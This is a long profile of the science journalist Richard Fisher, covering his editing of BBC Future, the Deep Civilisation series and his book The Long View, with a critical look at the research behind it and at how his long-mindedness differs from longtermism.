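# Richard Fisher: science journalist, BBC Future editor and author of The Long View

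## Who is Richard Fisher, and how did he come to edit BBC Future?

Richard Fisher is a British science journalist. He is a senior editor at Aeon, an online magazine of long essays, and an honorary professor in science communication at University College London. Before that he spent most of a decade at the BBC, where he edited the science website BBC Future. In 2023 he published *The Long View*, a book about short-term thinking.

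Fisher has written that he collected rocks and fossils when he was young, and kept trilobites, ammonites and crystals of blue john, a banded mineral from Derbyshire, in his bedroom. He studied geology at Durham University, where he also started reviewing DJ nights for a student website. According to a February 2020 profile from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, where he was a fellow in 2019-20, he found the reviews more fun than the degree and decided to try to get paid for writing. He left geology in 2002 and took a postgraduate course in magazine journalism at City University in London.

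He did keep the geologist's sense of scale. Deep time is the timescale of Earth's history, in millions and billions of years, and by extension an equally long future. The idea owes a lot to the Scottish geologist James Hutton, who in 1788 went by boat to Siccar Point, a headland on Scotland's east coast. Beds of sandstone there lie across the upturned edges of an older rock, greywacke. Hutton reasoned that the older beds must have formed flat on a sea floor, then hardened, tilted and worn down before the sandstone settled on top, and that this must have taken an enormous time. Geologists now put the gap between the two rocks at tens of millions of years, according to NASA. John Playfair, who was with Hutton, later wrote of the giddiness of looking into such an "abyss of time". The same reasoning applies to the future. The Edinburgh Geological Society explains in *Hutton's Unconformity at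 Siccar Point* that the slow processes that made those rocks are still at work and will carry on.

### New Scientist and the Starlite story

Fisher's first editing jobs were at New Scientist, the London science weekly, where he was a news editor and a features editor. *Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT announces 2019-20 fellowship class* (MIT News, May 2019) lists the news job as "senior news editor". The dates and order of the two jobs are unclear.

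He also wrote for the magazine. A good example of his reporting is his May 2012 feature on a plastic with the trade name Starlite, invented by Maurice Ward, a former hairdresser from Hartlepool in north-east England with no scientific training. The BBC programme *Tomorrow's World* tested Starlite in 1990. A presenter turned blowtorches on two eggs, one of them coated with the plastic. The bare egg shattered in seconds. The coated egg glowed red under the flame for minutes, but when the presenter took the torch away, the shell was only warm and the inside had not begun to cook.

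Ward then spent two decades failing to sell it. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Took a Secret Super-Material to His Grave*, which retells Fisher's story, he talked to private companies, defence researchers and NASA. Many of the scientists were sceptical until they ran tests, which Ward supervised closely. But he never settled on a buyer. The Verge's *Starlite*, another summary of the feature, gives some of the reasons: Ward would ask for £1 million one day and £10 million the next, and he worried that he could not defend his property in court against some of the world's largest companies. He never took out a patent, and he died in May 2011 without having told any scientist how Starlite worked.

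Fisher did not find the formula, but he reported that Ward had told a Utah radio station shortly before his death that his family knew it, so the secret may have outlived him. The family was keeping quiet about its plans. The feature relied on a television demonstration and on researchers who had tested Starlite while Ward watched. This was decent evidence that something had protected the egg, but it showed little about how the material would perform on an aircraft.

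Fisher was not the first to report on Starlite either. The journalist Rose George had already interviewed Ward, who told her about a visit to a British nuclear weapons site where scientists fired simulated nuclear flashes at his eggs. Fisher added an account of what became of the invention after the only man willing to talk about it had died. The Verge and Gizmodo both passed the story on without adding much reporting of their own. Gizmodo's writer praised the storytelling and urged readers to read the piece, and Gizmodo Australia reran the item. Interest in Starlite continued after the feature. KQED's *Miracle or Hoax* followed a team of students at the University of California, Merced, who were trying to recreate the formula with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, though nothing connects their project to Fisher's article in particular.

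The Starlite feature is almost certainly Fisher's work, because the magazine had a features editor named Richard Fisher. But the name is common, and his website doesn't list the feature among his writing.

### Editing BBC Future

BBC Worldwide, then the BBC's commercial arm, launched BBC Future in February 2012, a few months before the Starlite feature came out. The site is part of BBC.com, the international edition of the BBC's website, which carries advertising and had about 58 million users a month in 2011, according to BBC Worldwide (2012). It covers science, technology, health and the environment, and publishes features and columns rather than daily news. BBC Worldwide's *Welcome to BBC Future* (2012) lists sample questions, including why people remember faces and not names, and whether you should ever wake a sleepwalker. The carmaker Lexus sponsored the US launch, and one executive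 described the site as part of an effort to publish what readers crave and what advertisers "want to be associated with".

Fisher joined BBC Future after it launched. Its first editor was Jonathan Fildes, and his deputy was Simon Frantz, whom Scientific American interviewed during his first year in the job (*ScienceOnline2012 interview with Simon Frantz*). It is unclear how Fisher went from New Scientist to the editorship, or whether anyone else held the post between him and Fildes.

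Much of Fisher's work was commissioning, which meant choosing subjects and writers and then working with the writers on the text. A commission often begins with a pitch, a short proposal from a freelance writer. In *How to pitch to a science editor* (Vesper, Osman, Del Bello and colleagues, 2015), six editors asked for a specific story that fits into one sentence, with a line on why an audience would want to read it. Many editors also want at least two sources, one of them independent of the research. The editor and writer agree a fee, a length and a deadline once the pitch is accepted, and the writer should not change the angle without asking. None of the six editors worked for BBC Future, but most magazines follow a similar routine.

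When Fisher talks about the job he mostly talks about what happens after the draft arrives. He told his MIT profiler that he likes editing as a kind of problem-solving, because each writer needs something different from him. "Some writers leave lots of gaps, so you have to fill them," he said, while others put in too much and the editor has to take it out. He also spent time looking for new writers, and said he particularly enjoyed working with people early in their careers, since an editor can help them write the piece that will "catapult their career". (This is an editor's account of editing. A writer on the receiving end might put it differently.)

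Fisher seems to have become editor of BBC Future around the beginning of 2015, since the MIT profile of February 2020 said he had edited it for the past five years. The start would be 2014 if the profiler was counting back from his departure for the fellowship. Nine months before that profile, MIT News listed him as both managing editor of BBC.com features and editor of BBC Future, so he seems to have kept the science site when he took on the larger job. As managing editor, he also oversaw the teams behind BBC Culture, an arts site, and BBC Reel, which makes short factual videos. BBC Future won a Webby, an award for work on the internet, for its editorial writing in 2019, while he was in charge.

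It is unclear when Fisher became managing editor. In spring 2018, BBC Global News (2018) named Simon Frantz, the former deputy, as managing editor of BBC Features at a presentation for advertisers. Fisher may have succeeded him within the following year, or the BBC may have had more than one managing editor for features at a time.

Fisher's last BBC title was senior journalist. FUTURES Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023) gives the clearest sequence of his jobs, from New Scientist to managing editor to senior journalist at BBC Studios, writing and commissioning for BBC Future. Hachette Australia's *Richard Fisher*, a publisher's biography, gives the same title but names BBC Global News as his employer. European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*, a biography from around the end of his year at MIT, already describes him as a senior journalist, "with a role that has involved" leading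 BBC Future and overseeing the features sites. Senior journalist could therefore have been his formal grade all along, with the editorships as part of his duties. The Stratford Literary Festival (2024) still billed him as senior journalist for BBC Future in May 2024, so he probably left after that.

### Deep Civilisation

In January 2019 BBC Future began publishing Deep Civilisation, a series of essays that Fisher commissioned and opened himself. The series aimed to "stand back from the daily news cycle and widen the lens". Over several months, its writers would look at how people think across generations and what today's choices mean for descendants. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, reprinted this statement of aims.

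Fisher's opening essay was titled "The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat". Short-termism means giving too much weight to the near future and neglecting long-run consequences. A year later, he gave MIT the example of a politician up for re-election in a coal-mining area. The politician may know that the world is moving to renewable energy, but miners voting this year will decide whether he keeps his seat, so he has little reason to act on that knowledge.

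Fisher (2019) began with the year 2100, a date he admitted he had often used as a journalist without thinking much about who would be alive then. Millions of people now living will be, perhaps including his daughter, along with hundreds of millions not yet born. He argued that society increasingly neglects these people because the units of time that govern public life keep getting shorter. He borrowed the investor Esther Dyson's observation that politics runs on terms of office, fashion on seasons, companies on quarters, the internet on minutes and financial markets on milliseconds. He also used the sociologist Elise Boulding's phrase "temporal exhaustion", which describes people so out of breath from dealing with the present that they have no energy left to imagine the future.

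Boulding wrote that in 1978, and Fisher wondered what she would have made of the "relentless, Twitter-fuelled politics" of 2019. But if people were already worn out by the present before the web existed, the web can at most have made things worse, and the cause must be older. Dyson's list shows that different institutions work on different timescales, but not that any of them looks less far ahead than it used to. Parliaments had terms of office long before anyone worried about short-termism. Fisher evidently saw the gap in the argument himself, because the project he took to MIT in 2019 was to find out how short-termism became so widespread and whether it is simply part of human nature.

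The title also makes a stronger claim than the text. In the essay, Fisher wrote that researchers, artists, technologists and philosophers were converging on the idea that short-termism "may be" the greatest threat to the species this century. Short-termism is an indirect threat, because it stops people from dealing with dangers that kill, such as pandemics and climate change. On that reading, it makes little sense to rank it against those dangers, and the claim becomes the more modest one that a single bad habit makes many separate problems harder to solve.

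Much of the rest of the essay described people trying to break the habit. Fisher wrote about the Long Now Foundation's clock, which its engineers want to tick for 10,000 years, and Longplayer, a piece of music by Jem Finer designed to last 1,000 years. He also covered the Future Library in Oslo, where authors such as Margaret Atwood deposit books that nobody will read until 2114.

Anders Sandberg, who studied threats to humanity's future at Oxford, wrote the last essay, on the greatest long-term threats. He lists all fourteen pieces, by fourteen writers, on his blog. Several of the other writers also worked on catastrophe professionally. Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked whether the world is heading for the kind of collapse that ended earlier civilisations. His Cambridge colleague Simon Beard wrote about the long effort to tell right from wrong,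 and Seth Baum, who runs an American institute on global catastrophic risk, explained how catastrophes can change the course of humanity.

The remaining essays ranged more widely. The philosopher Roman Krznaric wanted to reinvent democracy for the long term. Brandon Ambrosino covered the evolution of religion, Lauren Holt covered the "post-natural" age, and David Robson asked whether human intelligence has peaked. Ella Saltmarshe and Beatrice Pembroke wrote about art, and Tom Chatfield contributed two pieces, one on technology and one on a simple rule for predicting the future. Mićo Tatalović, one of the six editors who gave advice on pitches in 2015, wrote about the strange forms that life on Earth might take. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation explained how to build something that lasts 10,000 years.

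That is a broad list for a features site funded by advertising. But judging by the titles, Fisher asked nobody to argue the opposite case, that people alive now have urgent needs and that guesses about distant centuries are a poor reason to make them wait. The praise also came from people with a stake in the series. Sandberg joked that he liked it partly because he got the last word, and the Long Now Foundation was applauding an essay that featured its own clock. Sandberg said the essays were about "long-termism", a word philosophers use for a specific moral view about the priority of the future, but most of the titles suggest something looser.

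Fisher organised a panel on the theme at the Hay Festival the same year. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019), the speakers were Krznaric, the astronomer Martin Rees and Sophie Howe, then the future generations commissioner for Wales.

He set out the editorial thinking behind this kind of work in a June 2020 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*. He argued that many newsrooms cannot cover climate change properly because their whole structure exists to report the past 24 hours or so, and that adding one more story to the homepage does not fix this. He wanted managers to pay for other forms of journalism and to reward reporters who look into the deep past and the further future. He called it "an abdication of our responsibilities as journalists" to say that a slow story does not fit the daily agenda.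 The criticism is fair, but he made it from an unusually comfortable position, since BBC Future had no daily agenda to fill. Deep Civilisation shows that a features site can publish such work, but leaves open whether a newsroom with daily bulletins to produce could do the same.

Fisher returned to geology in the short films he wrote and presented for the BBC. In the first of a trilogy on deep time, which he describes on his website without giving a date, he retraces Hutton's steps. He travelled to Siccar Point with David Farrier, who teaches literature at Edinburgh and writes about the traces people will leave for the far future. Along the same coast they came across a nuclear power station and a cement works, whose spent fuel and carbon emissions will also last for a very long time. Another film profiles Katie Paterson, the artist behind the Future Library, and an animated one starts from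 the idea that millions of people who will live in the next century are already alive. For another film, he went to Naples to look at its volcanoes, including a little-known danger under the city.

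## What did he study at MIT, and what does The Long View argue?

Fisher went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in August 2019 on a Knight Science Journalism fellowship, for an academic year away from editing. Ten science journalists a year now spend nine months at MIT on the fellowship, taking courses and each pursuing a research project, according to the program's *Knight Science Journalism Academic-Year Fellowship* page. The rules for Fisher's year, reproduced by the listings site Opportunities for Africans, required fellows to take at least one science course a semester and give up outside work unless the director agreed to it. They could write a book proposal as their project, but they could not arrive with a book contract or sell the proposal before the year ended in late May 2020.

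If Fisher kept to those rules, he sold *The Long View* after he left. He had started thinking about the book earlier. In March 2023, he wrote that he had been researching it for five years.

Fisher went to MIT with the question of whether short-termism is part of human nature or something recent. He also had a moral question, telling the Knight Science Journalism Program there that people had not worked out how much they were willing to sacrifice now for future generations.

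Fisher gave a partial answer in his June 2020 interview with the European Science-Media Hub. He said people are mentally able to think far ahead, but culture and psychology push them towards the near term. Europeans in the Middle Ages often saw time as a cycle of seasons and rulers. What the historian Lucian Hölscher calls the "discovery of the future" came in the 1700s, when geologists were learning the age of the Earth and writers began to set stories centuries ahead. Fisher said this lasted only briefly. He blamed near-term thinking in the present century on populist politics and capitalism's focus on short-term growth.

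That history only partly supports the idea of a modern decline. If only some European intellectuals took the long view, and only briefly, then short-sightedness looks more like the norm, and the recent change is in how much damage it can do. Fisher came close to saying this himself. He thought the present predicament was acute because climate change, pandemics and antibiotic resistance can only be solved by people who think further ahead. He called plastics in the ocean and nuclear waste in the ground "malignant heirlooms", and said he was still wrestling with how far people today are morally responsible for them.

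### The argument of the book

Wildfire, an imprint of Headline, published Fisher's *The Long View* as a 352-page hardback on 30 March 2023, with the subtitle *Why We Need to Transform How the World Sees Time*. The paperback followed on 28 March 2024 with the same subtitle. The Australian bookshop Abbey's seems to have listed one edition as *How to Escape the Age of Short-Termism*, which may have been a working subtitle, but a second retailer lists that edition with the original subtitle.

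The book has three parts, on the causes of short-termism, the psychology of time, and the long views that people have developed. Fisher condensed its argument in *Why we're trapped in short-term thinking* (2023), a feature for his old magazine, New Scientist. It starts with Kent Cochrane, who suffered an unusual brain injury in a motorcycle crash in 1981. A psychologist later asked him what he would be doing the next day, and Cochrane did not know. He said his mind was blank when he thought about it, and compared the feeling to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold on to.

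Cochrane had lost what psychologists call mental time travel, the ability to relive the past or imagine oneself in the future. Other animals have at most a little of it. In *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond*, an interview with Ivan (2023), Fisher gives the examples of scrub jays that hide food for later and a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo that stockpiled rocks to throw at visitors. Most people have the full ability, so Fisher needs to explain why they use it so little.

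Fisher attributes short-term thinking to temporal habits and temporal stresses. Temporal habits are psychological tendencies that shape how people think about time. One is salience bias, the tendency to focus on whatever is loud and urgent, which is why Elon Musk's tweets get more attention than the gradual loss of species. Temporal stresses are outside pressures that hold attention in the present, such as news cycles and quarterly targets. Fisher argues that the stresses amplify the habits, because modern institutions reward people for favouring the present, which they would tend to do anyway.

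The result is a "time-blinkered" society, by which he means one whose short-termism is so habitual that nobody notices it. In one of his examples, older people remember long drives that left the car windscreen covered in dead insects, while children have never seen this and don't know that anything is missing. Researchers call the effect shifting baseline syndrome, because each generation takes the world it was born into as normal. Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), a post by the futures researcher Andrew Curry, links Fisher's word to Rob Nixon's "slow violence", harm that builds up too gradually to make news.

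He calls the opposite long-mindedness, which means seeing the present as part of a long span of past and future, without ranking the future above the present. He used to say "long-termist", but philosophers had attached that word to a narrower moral view. As an example of long-mindedness, Fisher points to followers of Shinto in Japan, who have been rebuilding their grand Jingu shrine for more than 1,300 years. He doesn't object to people focusing on the present when they are dealing with an emergency or enjoying a meal, which he calls being "present-minded".

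The word "time-blinkered" fits the windscreens well but fits Fisher's political examples badly. In the 1980s David Stockman, a member of Ronald Reagan's administration, declined to back a social security reform that would have taken many years to play out, and told reporters that he would not spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010". Fisher also quotes Jean-Claude Juncker, the former president of the European Commission, who said that politicians know what to do but not how to get re-elected afterwards. Both men could see the future and had reasons to leave it alone. If that is typical of politics, making people more aware of long-run consequences will do little unless incentives also change. The book covers awareness much more fully than incentives, and it does not set out a programme for governments.

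His argument also fits some of the problems he lists better than others. It suits climate change and antibiotic resistance, because acting on them requires sacrifices now and brings most of the benefits later. But the New Scientist feature also lists income inequality and the risk of nuclear war. Inequality is largely a dispute among people alive at the same time, and a nuclear war could start today. A longer view might help with both, but it is hard to see short-termism as the main cause of either.

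### Can people learn a longer view?

In the hopeful half of the book, Fisher argues that people can change their "timeview", their sense of their own place between past and future. He draws partly on experiments. In 2017 Bettina Lamm and her colleagues gave German children and children from a farming community in Cameroon the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or hold out for two. The Cameroonian children were more likely to wait. In another study, children showed more restraint after researchers dressed them in green shirts and told them that green-shirt wearers wait.

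These experiments test patience, which is different from caring about strangers in 2100, because a child who waits for a second marshmallow gets to eat it herself. Much of Fisher's other evidence has the same limit. For example, he cites the finding that people with a strong future perspective floss more and do better in their studies, but a selfish person with good habits would do both.

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo offers more relevant evidence. He asked people to discuss policy with someone playing an "imaginary future person", or to put on ceremonial dress as citizens of 2060, and they became more generous towards future generations. Other researchers found that people felt a stronger duty to future generations after thinking about what earlier ones had given up for them, for instance in wars. Fisher does not report how long either effect lasted, which matters because his argument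 is about decades.

He draws the rest of his support from history and living traditions. Zoroastrians tend an everlasting flame, people in southern England keep re-chalking the White Horse of Uffington, and a poem in Utrecht's paving gains one letter every Saturday. *Stop All the Clocks*, Foster's review of the book, gives the example of Wells Cathedral, begun around 1175 and finished in 1490 by people who trusted in a future they would never see. These examples show that groups can keep something going for centuries. They are weaker evidence about how far ahead whole societies used to look, since we see only the traditions that survived, and each generation at Uffington only has to re-chalk the horse. Fisher could fairly answer that such traditions are useful because they produce long-term results without requiring special foresight from the people involved.

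### Quarterly reports, taxis and tenses

Three claims in Fisher's interview with Ivan for The Psychologist are specific enough to check against the research behind them, and some hold up much better than others.

Fisher's best example is quarterly reporting. In the early twentieth century the New York Stock Exchange asked listed companies to update the market every three months, and by 1931, according to Fisher, 63 per cent were doing so. He told Ivan that leaders who have to report this way invest less in research and infrastructure, and knowingly harm their companies' prospects. He relies mainly on Arthur Kraft of City, University of London, who sees two mechanisms. In "discipline", markets punish leaders who take the long view, and in "myopia", leaders make short-term choices in advance to keep investors happy.

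In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam studied the decades after 1950, when American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times. This let them compare firms that had just started reporting more often with similar firms that had not. Investment fell substantially at the firms that made the change.

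A second test, in Britain, had a different result. Britain required companies to issue quarterly statements from 2007 until 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), by Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal, found no significant change in investment when the rule came in. Few companies stopped issuing the statements when it ended, and those that stopped invested no more than those that continued. The two findings may be compatible, because the British statements could be much less detailed than American accounts. Still, Fisher's wording in New Scientist, that quarterly reporting "correlates with" lower spending, is safer than what he told The Psychologist. In September 2025 Donald Trump called for American companies to report every six months instead. The British experience suggests that many would keep reporting quarterly.

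Fisher's claim about taxis holds up less well. He told Ivan that it is hard to find a cab in New York when it rains because drivers have a daily earnings target. Rain brings more passengers, so drivers reach the target early and go home when they could earn the most. The idea goes back to *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), in which Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler studied drivers' trip sheets and found that they worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour.

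Henry Farber revisited the question with far more data, covering every taxi trip in the city from 2009 to 2013. His *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were better. There were fewer cabs on the road in the rain, but drivers earned no more per hour, so they could not have been hitting their targets early. Drivers may just find rain unpleasant to drive in. Targets may still play some part. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), by Neil Thakral and Linh Tô, found that money earned late in a shift makes a driver more likely to stop, while money earned early has little effect. But Fisher's version of the rain story is probably wrong, and he gives no caveat.

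The cab drivers were an odd example anyway, because Fisher was arguing that people take shortcuts when someone else gives them a target, and the drivers had supposedly set their own. He had a better example in New Scientist, from the historian Jerry Muller. When New York published scorecards of heart patients' death rates after surgery, many doctors stopped operating on the sickest patients.

Fisher is much more careful with the evidence on language. In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2013), the economist Keith Chen sorted languages by whether speakers have to mark the future. English speakers normally say that it *will* rain tomorrow, while Mandarin speakers say something like "tomorrow fall rain". Chen proposed that grammar like Mandarin's makes the future feel closer, so people provide for it more readily. He used large surveys to compare households with similar incomes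 and circumstances, often in the same country. Speakers of languages with a weak future tense, such as German and Mandarin, were 31 per cent more likely to have saved in a given year. Fisher also reports that these speakers retired with 39 per cent more wealth and were 29 per cent more likely to exercise.

Those effects are surprisingly large for a point of grammar. One worry is that peoples who speak related languages share customs as well as tenses, so a hundred languages do not amount to a hundred independent tests. Chen worked on this problem with two linguists, Seán Roberts and James Winters. In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015), they found that the link with saving weakened once they allowed for how languages are related, and that it was no longer reliable in their strictest test.

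Fisher also cites a study from Merano, a bilingual town in northern Italy (the interview misprints it as "Murano", an island near Venice). Matthias Sutter and colleagues, in *Language Group Differences in Time Preferences* (2018), offered about 1,150 primary school children a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. German-speaking children were about 16 percentage points more likely to wait than Italian-speaking children, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for family background and intelligence. Studying children in one town avoids the economic differences that complicate comparisons between countries, but it cannot separate the effect of the German language from that of a German-speaking upbringing. Fisher told Ivan that the children go to the same schools, but they probably do not, because the province runs separate school systems for the two languages.

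He said in the same answer that the evidence was "tentative", that other factors could be involved and that strong claims were hard to make. In New Scientist he added that it is far from established that language directs thought. Yet words play a large role in his own project. He avoids calling the future "far" or "distant" because the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope argue that people care less about the details of things that seem remote. Resilience also quotes him as saying that people who lack the language for the long term are "less likely to think about it". That is plausible, and a new vocabulary is easy to try, but neither Chen's surveys nor the study of children in Merano gives much reason to expect it to work.

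### Reviews and an award

Reviewers liked the book. Foster, writing in the Literary Review, called it "a war book" about the struggle for a view of time that gives people a chance of survival, and praised the research and the writing. He thought it self-evident that most governments and companies are dangerously short-termist, and advised doubters to read any newspaper. Newspapers are slightly awkward evidence for this, because Fisher thinks they are part of the reason people take a short-term view.

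In *The good ancestor*, a review for the New Zealand Listener, Meduna (2023) found the book's argument convincing and very readable. She praised Fisher as such a good storyteller that the stories "carry the entire book". This also points to a risk, because a good story about cab drivers is easier to remember than the study that undermines it. The criticism in her review concerns the longtermist movement, which she said had been faulted for its detachment from present suffering, and she credited Fisher with being well aware of that.

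Fisher quotes two reviews of The Long View on his website. The economist Tyler Cowen, in the Times Literary Supplement, called it "sprawling in its coverage, but clear throughout", and Josh Glancy, in the Sunday Times, hoped that politicians would read it. Authors pick such lines to sell books, so they are a poor guide to what else the reviewers thought.

The Adam Smith Institute is a free-market think tank in London, but its *Book Review* strongly recommended *The Long View*, which puts much of the blame for short-termism on the way modern capitalism works. The reviewer used the book to argue for building laboratories on protected green-belt land around Oxford and Cambridge, something politicians avoid for fear of losing votes. An environmentalist could use the same book to defend those fields. Fisher's argument does not settle what to do when two long-term goods compete for the same land.

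The book also won an award from the Association of Professional Futurists for the year's most significant futures works. The association's *IF Awards Winners 2023* lists it among 14 top submissions out of 106. Other winners included a card game, a green-transition exercise for the government of Uzbekistan and an art project about people gestating endangered seals.

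## How does his long view differ from longtermism, and what has he said about existential risk and AI?

*The Long View* came out in March 2023, an awkward time for a book about the long term. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill had published a book on longtermism in August 2022, with an endorsement from Elon Musk. Longtermism had grown out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how people can do the most good. Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent backer of that movement, and his company collapsed in November 2022. The month *The Long View* came out, Fisher wrote an essay for the American site Vox about how his view differed from longtermism.

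According to a 2022 explainer in The Conversation, MacAskill coined the name "longtermism" in 2017 for the view that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". Fisher's 2023 Vox essay, *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*, gives the three premises behind this view: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and people alive now can make their lives better or worse.

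Few people would dispute any of these, but together they can have far-reaching implications. Longtermists usually add that people's wellbeing counts equally no matter when they live. The Conversation gives the example of a choice between certainly helping a billion people today and a 1 per cent chance of helping a trillion people in the future. One per cent of a trillion is 10 billion, so on a simple calculation of expected benefit the gamble is ten times better, even though it will probably help nobody.

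How far longtermists follow such sums depends partly on which form of the view they hold. In the weak form, improving the long-term future is a key moral priority but not necessarily the only one, while in the strong form it is *the* key priority. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, describe two ways of acting on the view. People can reduce existential risks, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They can also try to put a surviving civilisation on a better course, with less climate damage or fewer repressive governments.

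### Neither longtermist nor neartermist

Fisher seems to accept all three premises, but he objects to the idea that they force a choice between longtermism and neartermism. Effective altruists use "neartermist" for people who work on problems such as poverty, disease and factory farming, and the word makes it sound as if everyone has to pick a side. Fisher wrote that while working on the book he had learned he was neither a longtermist nor a neartermist.

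He was once happy with the word, and his newsletter used to be called The Long-termist's Field Guide. The Long Now Foundation's *The vocabulary of long term thinking* describes his newsletter entry on the word "long", which covered "Longtermism (Oxford style)" alongside the Long Now and the *longue durée*, a French historians' term for change over centuries. After the Oxford sense of the word became the dominant one, he switched to "long-minded", and the newsletter is now The Long View: A Field Guide.

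In an article for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for younger and future generations, Fisher describes longtermism as one long view among many. He says longtermists reason from trade-offs, economic principles and thought experiments, and try to maximise the wellbeing of future people. His own long-mindedness is "broader than a calculation about the hypothetical unborn". He bases it on people's relationships with each other now and with the generations before them.

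In the Vox essay, he traces this idea to Edmund Burke, who wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who are to be born". John Stuart Mill told Parliament in 1866 that the world is lent to each generation, which has a duty to pass it on "with interest". Fisher also cites the Seventh Generation principle of the Iroquois Confederacy. People usually take it to mean that decisions should benefit the next seven generations, but some Native American scholars count the seven from great-grandfather to great-grandchild, with the living in the middle.

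Some longtermists like Burke too. In *Burkean longtermism*, published on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped write parts of MacAskill's book, argued that concern for the distant future should come from a sense of the long arc of time rather than from appeals to an ever-expanding moral circle. Fisher replied that this gets the history backwards, because longtermism is a modern variant of a much older principle. He is probably right about that, but in the same essay he talks about "extending one's circle of concern" to later generations, which is very close to the language Aschenbrenner wanted to drop.

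### A shrine and some cattle

The Jingu shrine, which Shinto followers in Japan keep rebuilding, is a good test of how much the difference matters in practice. Suppose a donor who cares about future people can pay for either the next rebuilding or a stockpile of masks against a pandemic. A longtermist would ask how many people each gift would help, by how much and with what probability, and would almost certainly choose the masks. Fisher, who would not start with that calculation, values the rebuilding because each generation takes over the task from the last and hands it on. He thinks that people who see themselves in such a chain stop treating future generations as strangers. That is a good reason to value the shrine, but it doesn't settle which gift the donor should make.

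Fisher heard another example, which involves a real sacrifice, from Cecil Abungu, a researcher who collects cases of long-term thinking in Africa. Young men of the Meru people in Kenya used to raid a neighbouring community's cattle every year, but they always left some animals behind so that the next generation could go raiding and win the same status.

The raiders gave up stolen cattle for people who came after them, without any theory of population ethics. Their concern was based on relationships, so it protected their successors but did nothing for the neighbours they had robbed. Fisher acknowledges the theft but moves on quickly. A longtermist would have to count the neighbours too, because impartiality covers people outside the family and the tribe as well as people in the future.

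### What longtermists can say back

One reply to Fisher is that weak longtermism leaves room for present needs. Someone can think the long-term future is a key priority and still give most of their money to malaria prevention. Fisher reports this reply himself, along with the point that reducing existential risk also protects people alive today, who would be the first to suffer if the world ended. His complaint about a "zero-sum framing" therefore applies mainly to strong longtermism.

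Longtermists can also say that their causes compete for very little money. They estimate that annual spending on these causes in the early 2020s was very roughly $200 million, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of world income. This is a better answer for governments than for effective altruists, who have limited donations to give and must choose between pandemic research and malaria.

Longtermists don't have to rely on arithmetic either. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the best-known longtermists, has suggested that duties to future generations may come from the work that earlier generations did for us. This is close to Burke's view, and it makes Fisher's contrast between relationships and calculation seem too simple.

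The remaining disagreement is mostly about numbers and distance in time. Relationships weaken across generations. Fisher's daughter could live to see 2100, and he can imagine her grandchildren or great-grandchildren seeing the start of the 23rd century, but nobody has a relationship with a person born in the year 12,000. He could answer that each generation only has to look after the next one or two, because those generations will do the same in turn. That works for soil or a shrine, where neglect soon shows, but badly for buried nuclear waste, which might harm nobody for many generations and then harm people with no personal tie to those who buried it. Longtermists don't have this problem, because they count those people from the start.

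### When the present and the future conflict

Fisher ends the Vox essay by saying that long-mindedness "needn't involve making a choice" between caring about the near term and the long term. People can care about both, but a government can only spend the same billion pounds once, on hospitals now or on sea walls for 2100.

His best evidence against a trade-off comes from the Future Library in Oslo. He went to the 2022 ceremony, where Tsitsi Dangarembga and Karl Ove Knausgaard handed over manuscripts for readers in 2114. Between 200 and 300 people came, and none of those Fisher met seemed to think of it as a sacrifice. He says, believably, that the morning gave them a sense of meaning. But they gave up only a Sunday morning and the chance to read some books. The same mood would be harder to find where people stand to lose more, such as at a meeting about closing a coal mine.

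Fisher offers something like a rule. He argues that the greatest legacy people can leave is choice, because they can't predict what later generations will need any better than people a century ago could have predicted our needs. So the present generation should leave a sustainable world in which its successors can decide their own path. This gives priority to preventing irreversible harm, which was also the idea behind the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau's campaign in the 1990s for a bill of rights for future generations. Fisher doesn't specify in the essay how much the living should sacrifice to keep those choices open, though he had gone to MIT with almost exactly that question.

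He may think politics should answer it. He wants the long view to be "plural and democratic", and he points to Wales's appointment of a second future generations commissioner in December 2022 and to talk of a future generations bill in the House of Lords. Such institutions can put future people's interests on the agenda, although, as Barrett and Schmidt note, future people cannot take part in politics themselves. Fisher would also like philosophers to explore how longtermism might combine with virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. He suggests "temporal virtues" such as temperance and humility, but says he isn't qualified to work out how they fit.

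There are still good reasons for his caution. Someone who refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of people won't persuade himself to neglect people alive today for an unlikely future benefit. An indirect approach might also work well by longtermists' own standards. The Conversation suggests that building solidarity and stronger shared institutions could prepare the world for surprises better than projects aimed at specific threats.

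Later in 2023 Fisher published a newsletter issue called "The seven dangers of long-term thinking". The Vox essay already warns against a few of them, including planning a utopia, trying to steer the future from the present, and committing fanatical acts to prevent some very unlikely disaster.

### A rebuke or an olive branch?

Two readers interpreted the Vox essay in opposite ways. Andrew Curry, writing in Resilience, thought Fisher was criticizing effective altruists for believing that people can't help future generations if they are busy helping present ones. Curry was plainly no fan of the movement himself, and joked that its name makes everyone else sound like an ineffective altruist. But the day before the book came out, someone posted the essay on the movement's own discussion forum and called it a more pluralist version of longtermism. The poster was tired of articles about how far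 people might take longtermism, and was pleased to find one about its broad appeal.

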